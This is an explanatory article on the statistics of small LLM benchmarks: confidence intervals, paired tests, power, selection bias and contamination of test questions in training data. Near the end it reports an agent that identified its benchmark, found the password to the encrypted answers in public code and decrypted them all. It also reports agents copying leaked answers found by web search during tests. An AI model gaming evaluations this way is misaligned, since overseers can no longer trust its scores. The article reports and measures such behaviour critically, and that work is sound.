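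For grouped data, Anglin recommends using a smaller effective number of items and, when there are few groups, a multiplier larger than 1.96. The standard multiplier for 20 groups is 2.09. With that multiplier and 45 effective questions, the Wilson interval for the adapted model runs from about 55% to 82%. A team can make this correction if it records the source of every question, and it can avoid most of the problem by taking only one or two questions from each document.

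### Asking each question more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. A score therefore depends on luck in two ways, through the questions that happened to be in the set and the answers that the model happened to give. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If the model answers each of n questions K times and the team averages the marks, then

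variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Repetition reduces only the variance between runs. Miller works through an example in which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly over the questions, from 0 to 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs 1/6. On a set of 100 questions, the usual interval would shrink as follows:

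| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | Interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 67% | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 50% | 6.9 points |
| 6 | 44% | 6.5 points |
| unlimited | 33% | 5.7 points |

Repeated runs may narrow the interval less for real models. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average away. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. In the running example, a 14% reduction would turn 9 points into just under 8.

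Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. They point out that repeated runs would make more difference at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the score steadier. In a true-or-false test, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at normal temperature will always get it right at temperature zero, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. This removes the variation between runs, but the model's chance of success now varies more from question to question, and repeating the test can't reduce that. The average score may also change. If the model's chances are spread evenly across the questions from one third to 100%, it averages 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers directly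 with a letter, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct letter as the mark, which removes the variation between runs without changing the temperature.

It is also a common mistake to count repeated answers as separate questions. If the adapted model answers 100 questions five times each and gets 350 of the 500 answers right, putting n = 500 into the formula gives an interval of 4 points either way. But the five answers to one question form a group, just like five questions about one document. Zhou and colleagues found that such intervals on their 99 programming problems were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. For the score on those 99 problems alone, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because differences between problems add no uncertainty when the set of problems is fixed. If the same factors held for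 the running example, the correct interval would be about 8 points either way for the field and 2 points for the 100 questions alone.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in strategic games, found an even larger effect. Its Wilson intervals assumed that repeated trials of the same game situation were independent. Intervals that accounted for the grouping of trials by situation were typically 4.1 times as wide.

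The narrower interval is right when the exact questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose published questions candidates are supposed to learn. It is too narrow for a claim about a whole field, yet Wang notes that leading evaluations still ignore the variation between questions. A report of "70%, plus or minus 1 over five runs" may be accurate about the runs, but the true accuracy in the field could still be 62%.

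Repeated runs can still be worthwhile for hand-made sets, because an expert's question costs far more than a model's answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs would make the best use of a budget on their benchmark if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one answer. At ten times that cost, about 16 runs would be best, but stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. Two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

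### Watson & Holmes

Leelawat and Griffin measured several sources of uncertainty separately for their detective test, Watson & Holmes. Each of its 37 questions is marked from 0 to 3. They compared models with five computer science students, and ran two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, through the whole test five times.

The total score had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. The marks on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, which gives a standard error of 0.89 ÷ √37, or 0.15. The combined standard error for a single run is √(0.08² + 0.15²), or 0.17. This may be slightly too high, because the spread of marks between questions already includes some variation between runs. Averaging five runs reduces the variation between runs from 0.08 to 0.04, but the combined standard error only falls from 0.17 to 0.15. A 95% interval for GPT-5's average score of 2.10 would extend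 about 0.3 either way.

Leelawat and Griffin also estimated where each model would rank among people like the students. They bootstrapped the students, the questions and the runs, first separately and then together.

| What varied | GPT-5's percentile (estimate 98) | GPT-4.1's percentile (estimate 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Students | 93–100 | 1–82 |
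| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

If they had reported only the variation between runs, GPT-4.1 would have seemed close to the average student. With all three sources included, it could be anywhere from the bottom of the group to the 91st percentile. Their conclusion that GPT-4.1 performed at average human level is therefore much weaker than their conclusion about GPT-5, because GPT-5 remains in the top 14% even at the lower limit.

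These ranges are probably still too narrow. Each detective case has two to five questions, and Leelawat and Griffin describe resampling individual questions rather than whole cases. They found that the models did worse relative to the students on longer cases, so marks within a case are probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, the standard error from the questions would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19. The bootstrap is also unreliable for samples this small, and five students are too few to show how much human solvers differ.

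## When is a reported gain more than noise?

In the running example, the adapted model got 70 of 100 questions right and the original got 62. Suppose at first that each model had answered its own set of 100 questions. Luck would then affect the two scores separately, and the standard error of the gain would combine both:

standard error of the gain = √(4.6² + 4.9²) = 6.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13 points, either side of the 8-point gain, so it runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21. But this calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions.

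### Comparing the models question by question

A paired comparison looks at how the two models did on each question. Here is one way in which scores of 62 and 70 could arise:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted right | 58 | 12 |
| Adapted wrong | 4 | 26 |

The gain comes entirely from the 16 discordant questions, which one model got right and the other got wrong. The adapted model got 12 of these right and the original got 4. The 58 questions that both models got right and the 26 that both got wrong don't affect the gain.

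McNemar's test uses only these questions. If neither model were better, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, 7.7% of the time, so the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not statistically significant.

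Other splits give the same two accuracies but different p-values:

| Only the adapted model right | Only the original right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 27 | 19 | 0.30 |
| 38 | 30 | 0.40 |

The 27 to 19 split is roughly what we would expect if the models' results were unrelated, and 38 to 30 is the largest possible disagreement. The gain is significant only if the models disagreed on 12 questions or fewer. A paper that reports only the scores of 62% and 70% therefore doesn't show whether the gain is significant, but adding the two counts in the split would settle the question.

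Miller suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' marks, which serves the same purpose. For example, a reader can work out from the accuracies and a correlation of 0.66 that the split was 12 to 4.

Miller's paired method gives each question a difference of 1, 0 or −1 and calculates the standard error of the average difference. For the 12 to 4 split this is 3.9 points, compared with 6.7 for separate question sets. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points, which just excludes zero, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.08. The exact test is safer here because the interval relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for only 16 discordant questions.

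Under the exact test, a gain of fewer than six questions cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the models agree on every other question. The p-value is 0.06 for a split of 5 to 0 and 0.03 for a split of 6 to 0. Six questions is 6 percentage points on a set of 100, 15 on a set of 40 and 30 on a set of 20.

### The Bayesian version

Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for paired comparisons on simulated data. On small sets, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference much too rarely. Their method assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and answers correctly if that score is above zero. Each model's hidden scores follow a bell curve, whose position determines the model's true accuracy. The correlation between the two models' scores determines how often they succeed on the same questions.

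The prior is again uniform for the accuracies. It allows any correlation but favours positive ones, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from this prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed results, and draws a new sample according to the weights. In the new sample, the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy gives the interval, and the share of combinations in which the adapted model is more accurate gives the probability that it is better.

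Bowyer and colleagues consider an unpaired version a reasonable alternative that is easier to program. It draws each model's accuracy separately from the Beta distribution used for a single score. For the running example, it gives an interval for the gain of −5 to 21 points and an 88% chance that the adapted model is better.

The chance that the adapted model is better is higher if the calculation takes into account that both models answered the same questions. A simple way to do this is to count only the discordant questions, which one model got right and the other got wrong, and to assume beforehand that every possible share of wins for the adapted model is equally likely. The chance is then 99.4% if the adapted model wins 9 of these questions and loses 1, 97.5% for 12 to 4 and 95.3% for 15 to 7.

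A 95% chance is consistent with a p-value of 0.13 because the calculation behind the 95% assumes that large gains and losses were as plausible as small ones before the test, and it gives no extra weight to the possibility that adaptation did nothing. Someone who has seen many adaptations make no difference should be less confident than these figures suggest.

### How small a gain can a set detect?

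Before testing, a team can estimate whether its question set is large enough. Power is the chance that a statistical test detects a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real difference that the test would detect at a chosen power, usually 80%.

Miller derives it from the standard error of the gain, here called s. A measured gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96s. Measured gains scatter around the true gain, δ, in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84s. For 80% of them to be significant, δ − 0.84s has to equal 1.96s, so

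δ = 2.8 × s = 2.8 × √(V ÷ n)

where n is the number of questions and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. V has three parts:

V = ω² + σ²(A) ÷ K(A) + σ²(B) ÷ K(B)

The first part, ω², measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. Each of the other two parts is one model's variation between runs, divided by the number of answers that model gives to each question.

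Miller's main example sets ω² to 1/9 and assumes no variation between runs. A set then needs 969 questions to detect a gain of 3 points, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new sets. Assuming no variation between runs is optimistic for models that write out their answers. If each model's variance between runs is 1/6, as in Miller's example of repeated answers, the set needs four times as many questions, or nearly 3,900.

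With that variation between runs, Miller calculates a minimum detectable effect for 198 questions of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. For 100 questions, the same formula gives about 18.7 points with one answer and 10.6 with ten, so the running example's 8-point gain would be too small to detect reliably even with ten answers.

Miller's value for ω², 1/9, should be 1/12. The example again assumes that each model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives a variance of 1/12 for each model. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes the covariance 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The published value would need a correlation of one third. The correction reduces the number of questions needed from 969 to 727, and the thresholds for 100 questions to 18.1 and 9.6 points.

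The other assumptions matter more. The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from the field, so the threshold would be higher if several questions were about the same document. It also assumes that the two models often disagree. When each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, V is approximately the share of questions that only one model gets right. Miller's figures imply that this happens on 44 of 100 questions, almost as many as if the models' results were unrelated.

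An adapted model and its original often agree on most questions. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 medical exam questions with and without passages from 18 textbooks. The passages lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 85.6% (McNemar's test, p = 0.0002). A difference of 39 questions gives that p-value only if one version was right and the other wrong on a little over 100 of the 1,000.

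That is about half as many disagreements as two unrelated models with these accuracies would have had. If the same proportion held in the running example, about 22 questions would be discordant, split 15 to 7, and the gain would have a p-value of 0.13. This is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning may change more or fewer answers than retrieval does.

| Share of discordant questions | Minimum detectable effect with 100 questions | Questions needed to detect 8 points |
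|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 points | 123 |
| 16% | 11.2 points | 196 |
| 22% | 13.1 points | 270 |
| 44% | 18.7 points | 545 |

A question set can detect smaller gains when the two models disagree on fewer questions. But the gain can't be larger than the share of questions that only one model answers correctly, so if an adaptation changes only 5% of the answers, a set of 100 questions will almost never show whether it helped.

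### Why published gains tend to be too large

A test with low power can miss real improvements, and it also exaggerates the improvements it does find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warned of this exaggeration and found that underpowered experiments were common in research on language processing.

Suppose that, across all questions in the field, the adapted model is right and the original wrong on 12%, and the reverse is true on 4%, so the adapted model is really 8 points better. With a set of 100 questions, the exact test would detect this gain only about 44% of the time, mostly when the questions chosen happened to favour the adapted model. The average gain among the significant results would be about 11 points, so if only teams with significant results publish, the published gains will overstate the true gain by about 3 points on average.

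The exaggeration is worse for smaller effects. On a 100-question set, a true gain of 3 points is significant only if it is measured as 6 points or more, at least twice its true size.

A team also overstates its gain when it tries many versions and reports the best. Developers who add retrieval choose how to divide the documents, how many passages to supply and which program searches for them. Suppose they try ten variants that all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant would score about 77% by chance alone.

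That figure assumes that the ten scores are independent. But the variants and the original model all answer the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. An easy set raises all the scores and leaves the gain unchanged. If each pair of models disagrees on 16 of the 100 questions, choosing the best of ten variants adds about 4.4 points to the gain. If each pair disagrees on ten, it adds about 3.4.

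An ordinary significance test doesn't correct for testing several variants and reporting the best one. A variant that is no better than the original has up to a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. With ten such independent variants, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is up to 22%.

Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, tuned a retrieval system on 46 sample questions and then tested it on 350 others. They compared four search programs, three different numbers of retrieved passages and several settings for how randomly the model chose its words, which makes at least 12 combinations. A score on 46 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. If the combinations were equally good and their scores independent, selection alone could have added about 12 points to the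 best score on those 46 questions.

Such luck was much less likely on the larger set. On its 350 questions, standard retrieval raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 50.3% to 56.6%. Nguyen and colleagues advise against treating the settings chosen on 46 questions as universally best.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the variant on some questions and measure its gain on others, but splitting a small set makes smaller gains harder to detect. If a team uses 50 of its 100 questions for choosing, a gain on the other 50 has to be at least 12 points to be significant. Alternatively, the team can test every variant on all the questions and require stronger evidence for each. He and colleagues made 15 comparisons among six systems and required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 15, or 0.0033. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* is a good example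 of reporting. For each system, it lists the paired change in accuracy on 450 questions, the exact McNemar p-value and a second p-value corrected for the number of comparisons. These corrections work only if the team counts every variant it tried, including those it abandoned.

### Gains that researchers claimed or declined to claim

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave six leading models 300 medical questions that the same models had written. The scores ranged from 85.7% to 91.7%, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.07), and Prem and colleagues didn't claim that any model was better. They reported that their test had 80% power only for differences of at least 9.2 points, and noted that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equal.

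On 90 of the questions, the models together got 85 right (94.4%) and the physicians got 77 right (85.6%). McNemar's test for this difference gave a p-value of 0.08.

These figures are enough to work out how many questions were discordant, meaning that only one side answered them correctly. The models got eight more questions right than the physicians, and only a split of 12 to 4 gives a p-value that rounds to 0.08. A split of 11 to 3 would give 0.06, and 13 to 5 would give 0.10. So the models alone were right on 12 questions and the physicians alone on four. Both were right on 73 and both were wrong on one.

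Prem and colleagues planned the study assuming that models and physicians would disagree on 30% of the questions, which would allow them to detect a gap of 14 to 15 points. The actual disagreement was 18%, which made the comparison somewhat more sensitive than planned, but a gap of 9 points was still too small to detect. The rule for combining the models' answers also favoured the models, because it counted a question as correct if three of the six got it right.

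*MedDiscover* (Patel, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) compared two programs that search for passages in papers on metabolic disorders, MedCPT, which was trained on biomedical literature, and Ada, a general-purpose program from OpenAI. Experts had written 30 questions, and the comparison used the 20 that every system in the study had answered. The differences between the two programs were modest and mostly not significant. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that the set was too small to show subtle effects, and they turned to a larger one.

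Patel and colleagues then used a language model to write about 600 more questions. On these, the average correctness score was 0.968 with Ada and 0.980 with MedCPT (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹). They describe the gain as modest but significant.

The claim is much weaker than the p-value suggests. The reference answers for the 600 questions were identical to the responses being evaluated, so the scores could not show whether those responses were right. Each search program also had its own 300 questions, and one group may have been easier to score. A tiny p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for a difference, but a flaw in the test can still cause one. The 20 expert questions, which showed no clear winner, are better evidence about the two programs.

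Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) were more careful with small differences. Their test, *QuantEval*, has 660 questions on financial knowledge, 855 on quantitative reasoning, and 60 tasks that involve writing trading programs. They warn that differences of one to three points on the two larger parts may be noise. They also trained a financial model with 7 billion weights on further financial examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The last two columns here are calculated as if the scores came from separate samples, because the paper doesn't report which questions only one of the two models got right.

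| Part | Before | After both stages | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.9 points | −3.5 to 7.3 |
| Reasoning | 42.8% | 48.4% | 5.6 points | 0.9 to 10.3 |

The gain in reasoning is significant even without accounting for the pairing, which would probably narrow the interval. The gain in knowledge could easily be luck. This fits Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the training improved reasoning. However, the model may also have scored higher because the training examples resembled the test questions, since about 7,000 of them came from the same production process.

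They are less cautious about the second stage of training, which lowered the knowledge score from 53.2% to 52.2%. They interpret the drop as a tension between recalling facts and reasoning, but it amounts to about seven questions out of 660. A net loss of seven is statistically significant only if the model lost seven correct answers and gained none, or lost eight and gained one. At least 651 questions would therefore have to be scored the same before and after, and another round of training would probably change more results than that.

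The closest match to the running example is in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, which tested four medically fine-tuned models with and without a system that searches and reasons in several rounds. The widths of its intervals imply a little over 100 questions. The smallest Llama model's score rose from 67% to 75%, with widely overlapping intervals (58–77% and 66–84%). But the other three models also improved, by 7 to 10 points, and the average gain of 8 points had a p-value of 0.001.

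A gain across four models is better evidence than a gain in one, because a lucky run of answers is unlikely to affect them all. It is less than four times as strong, though, because all four models answered the same questions. If those questions happened to suit the search system, every model would benefit.

### When a small set is enough

Small sets can establish large gains. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, two specialists marked answers to 85 questions about German guidelines on diseases of the brain's blood vessels. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 17 questions right (20.0%) without retrieval and 49 (57.6%) with it. These two accuracies alone are enough to show that the gain is more than noise, because even if the two versions had never been right on the same question, a split of 49 to 17 in favor of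 retrieval would give a p-value of about 0.0001.

The four systems that used retrieval scored between 56.6% and 70.6% on the same 85 questions, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The tests treated the systems' results as separate samples, which may have hidden a real difference. The best system got about 12 more questions right than the worst. In a paired test, that gap would be significant if the two systems' results had differed on 30 questions or fewer, although a correction for multiple comparisons would lower that limit.

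QuantEval's 60 programming tasks show the same pattern. Nine of the ten open models that Kang and colleagues tested never produced a program that ran, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each succeeded on 65% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 53%. Sixty tasks are enough to distinguish 0% from 53%, but probably too few to distinguish 53% from 65%. The paper draws conclusions only from the larger gaps.

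With a 12 to 4 split, pairing reduces the running example's standard error as much as nearly tripling the number of questions in two separate sets would. Collecting several answers to each question can reduce it further if the model's answers vary from run to run.

Choosing between two models takes less evidence than publishing a claim about them. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied how well small selections of questions from large benchmarks preserve the ranking of models. Their measure, the minimum detectable ability difference, is the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which the selection ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. They calculated it from the results of several hundred models, repeating each experiment 50 times with different questions and models.

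With ten questions chosen at random from MMLU, two models had to be 20 points apart to be ranked reliably. Methods that choose informative questions did better, but even the best needed a gap of 3 to 6.5 points, depending on the benchmark. At about 250 questions, random selection was as good as the other methods, and a gap of 2 points was enough. Among 32 models with 8 billion weights each, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on the full benchmark, too close for a selection of 25 questions to rank reliably.

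These thresholds are much lower than Miller's because the measure doesn't require a significant result. A set will put two models in the right order 80% of the time if the true gap between them is 0.84 standard errors, but getting a significant result 80% of the time takes a gap of 2.8. With 100 questions, 16% of them discordant, those gaps are about 3.4 and 11.2 points. However, Yauney and colleagues drew their selections from large benchmarks, and a hand-made set that represents its field poorly will do worse.

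If both versions cost the same and a team only has to choose between them, it can reasonably pick the one that scored 70. The team needs more evidence if adaptation is expensive or if it wants to tell others that the adaptation works. If exactly one of the two versions answers correctly on 16% of questions, writing another 100 questions would raise the chance of detecting a true 8-point gain from 44% to nearly 80%.

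## How do test questions reach a model, and how much do they raise its score?

A statistically significant gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more about the field. The adapted model's training data may have included some of the 100 questions, and the model may have memorized the answers. A significance test can't detect this, and contamination even makes a gain look more significant, because memorizing an answer turns a wrong reply into a right one and almost never the reverse. If the running example's whole gain came from eight memorized answers, the discordant questions would split 8 to 0, with a p-value of 0.008.

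### How questions get into training data

Benchmark makers often publish their questions and answers on sites such as GitHub or in a paper's appendix. AI developers collect terabytes of web text to train models, including these questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list three other routes: blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions, collections of questions and answers for fine-tuning, and developers who deliberately add test questions to the training data to raise their scores. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, and for 13.8% of them the results contained both much of the question's wording and the correct answer.

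*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact strings in about 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Its makers searched for questions from 24 well-known benchmarks and then read some of the pages where they found them. Some questions, such as the AIME competition problems, had been on the web before anyone put them in a benchmark. Online quizzes had copied others from a benchmark. Blogs and papers had quoted a question as an example, which is an easy mistake for a specialist team to make when it announces its new set. In a web crawl from January 2025, 64% of the matches included the correct answer with the question, and another 30% included only the question.

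A question can also leak through translation. A model that has memorised one of MGSM's mathematics problems in one language may be able to answer it correctly in the other nine.

Questions can also get into the smaller datasets that developers use after pre-training. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers publish its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had been reporting scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

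With closed models, researchers have to infer such leaks from behaviour. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computing tasks and checks their work with hidden tests. One task is to write a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't specify any vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that this model had been exposed to hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

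### Finding the answer during the test

A model with web search can find a page with a test question and its answer during the test, even if it never saw the question in training. It can then copy the answer instead of working it out. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how finding leaked answers online affects scores on six sets of medical questions. It mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web repeatedly before answering. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. It opened a page that gave away the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and got about 95% of those right. It scored 84% on questions where its searches returned exam sites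 or dataset pages but it opened no page with the question or answer. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without the leak, finding the answers added about 2.5 points, and most of the 15-point gain came from legitimate searching.

The risk depends heavily on how widely people have copied a set. On MedXpertQA, a newer set, an agent found leaked answers to only about 1% of 2,450 questions. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the much-copied MedQA. The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That is only about six questions, so luck could account for much of it.

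Some models do more than open a web page that happens to contain the answers. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, found the password for the encrypted answers in public code, and decrypted all 1,266.

### Copies, near copies and practice

NuclearQA includes a question about the number of neutrons in a uranium-238 atom. A model could have seen an exact copy in training, with the same wording and the answer, 146. It could also have seen a near copy, which might say that uranium-238 has 92 protons and ask for the number of neutrons, or a practice question about another isotope, such as plutonium-239, which has 145. Both copies reveal the answer. The practice question teaches only the method, subtracting the number of protons from the mass number, which would be a fair way for a student to learn to answer the test question.

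Developers usually filter exact or nearly exact copies of test questions out of training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and artificial training examples derived from them.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such near copies in all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pre-training text. They looked for passages close in meaning to a test question, then had a model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one near copy, and so did 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies they found.

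Some of these may not be leaks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done without having heard of MBPP. The number of neutrons in uranium-238 must likewise appear in thousands of texts, and a model that learned it from a textbook has learned it in the ordinary way. The near copies become a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

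Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect by training models on copies of test questions. They used MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems, which is small enough to resemble a hand-made set. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of the problems, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and tested it on both halves.

| Training material | Half with copies in training | Other half |
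|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% |
| Near copies | 86–88% | 86–88% |
| Texts on similar topics | – | 65–69% |

The model improved by about 20 points on problems it had never seen. Its score on a related test of detective puzzles stayed at 28%, although that test was so hard that the model was close to guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at one benchmark's type of question but not at the wider skill. Some of the improvement probably came from learning from the stronger model's reasoning. Texts on similar topics made almost no difference, so the format and method of the questions must have mattered more than the subject.

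The effect of near copies varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, they hardly helped and sometimes lowered the score. On MBPP, they raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. A specialist team that fine-tunes on questions in the same style as its test could get either result, and could tell which only by using a second test written by other people.

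### What a leaked question adds

Suppose that a model with an accuracy of a has seen a share c of the questions, and that it recalls the answer to each of these with probability r. When it doesn't recall the answer, it does as well as it would have done anyway. Its score is then

score = (1 − c)a + c(r + (1 − r)a) = a + c·r·(1 − a)

The factor 1 − a appears because a leak only helps with questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. In the running example, the original model has an accuracy of 62%. If 20 of the 100 questions leaked during adaptation and the adapted model recalls every answer, its score rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.38, or 7.6 points, to 69.6%. An adaptation that taught the model only those 20 answers would therefore produce almost the whole reported gain.

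| Leaked questions | Recalled every time | Recalled half the time | Recalled one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 points | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 7.6 points | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 19 points | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 38 points | 19 | 7.6 |

A faint memory of the whole set adds as much to a model's score as a perfect memory of a fifth of it. A leak raises scores most when the set is hard or the model is weak. A model that already gets 90% of answers right gains only 2 points from perfectly recalling 20 answers in a 100-question set.

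If the leak happened in pre-training, the base model and the version adapted from it may both have seen the questions. Suppose their true accuracies are 62% and 70%, and both recall the same 20 answers out of 100. They then score 69.6% and 76%, so the measured gain shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 and part of the real improvement is hidden. If only the adapted model has seen the questions, it can appear to improve when it hasn't.

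The formula assumes that leaked questions are as difficult as the rest and that the model benefits only on the questions it saw. The MuSR experiment shows that a model can also benefit substantially on questions it did not see, which makes the true inflation larger than the formula's estimate.

### Models that write out the test

Qin and colleagues published the most direct recent evidence of leaks in November 2026. They tested four base models, which have only been pre-trained and continue whatever text they are given. To test a base model on a benchmark, researchers show it a few solved questions, then an unsolved one, and normally stop it after its answer. Qin and colleagues let the models continue. A base model usually then invents more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test, in the right order and with the answers. In one case,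 ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote 15 more questions from OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, and 14 of them matched the original completely.

A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, all its options and the reference answer together, identical except for capitals and spacing. Questions that already appeared in the prompt did not count. In programming tests, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a program that worked. ERNIE even reproduced a typo from HumanEval, "examble".

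These are the shares of the questions that each model reproduced, for eight of the 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GPQA-Main | 448 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
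| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |

WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can write the other, and the WinoGrande results are not evidence of a leak. For the other sets, a long exact match that includes the wrong options is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the question. A result of zero is much weaker evidence against a leak, because a model may have memorized questions that this method doesn't get it to reproduce. ERNIE reproduced the question text for 44.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the options and answer as well for only 34.6%.

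The differences between the models suggest that developers have some control over leaks. All four come from companies that train on huge amounts of text, yet ERNIE reproduced most of OpenBookQA and the others reproduced none of it. The public web also seems unlikely to be the source of all the leaked questions. *Infini-gram mini* gives results for two crawls from early 2025, which contained at most one of HumanEval's 164 problems, while ERNIE reproduced 158. Later crawls may contain more, but a model that reproduces a test in order has probably trained on the test file itself.

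### Marking the leaked questions wrong

Qin and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, the Anti-Hack score. They marked every leaked question wrong, whatever the model had answered, but kept it in the total number of questions. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

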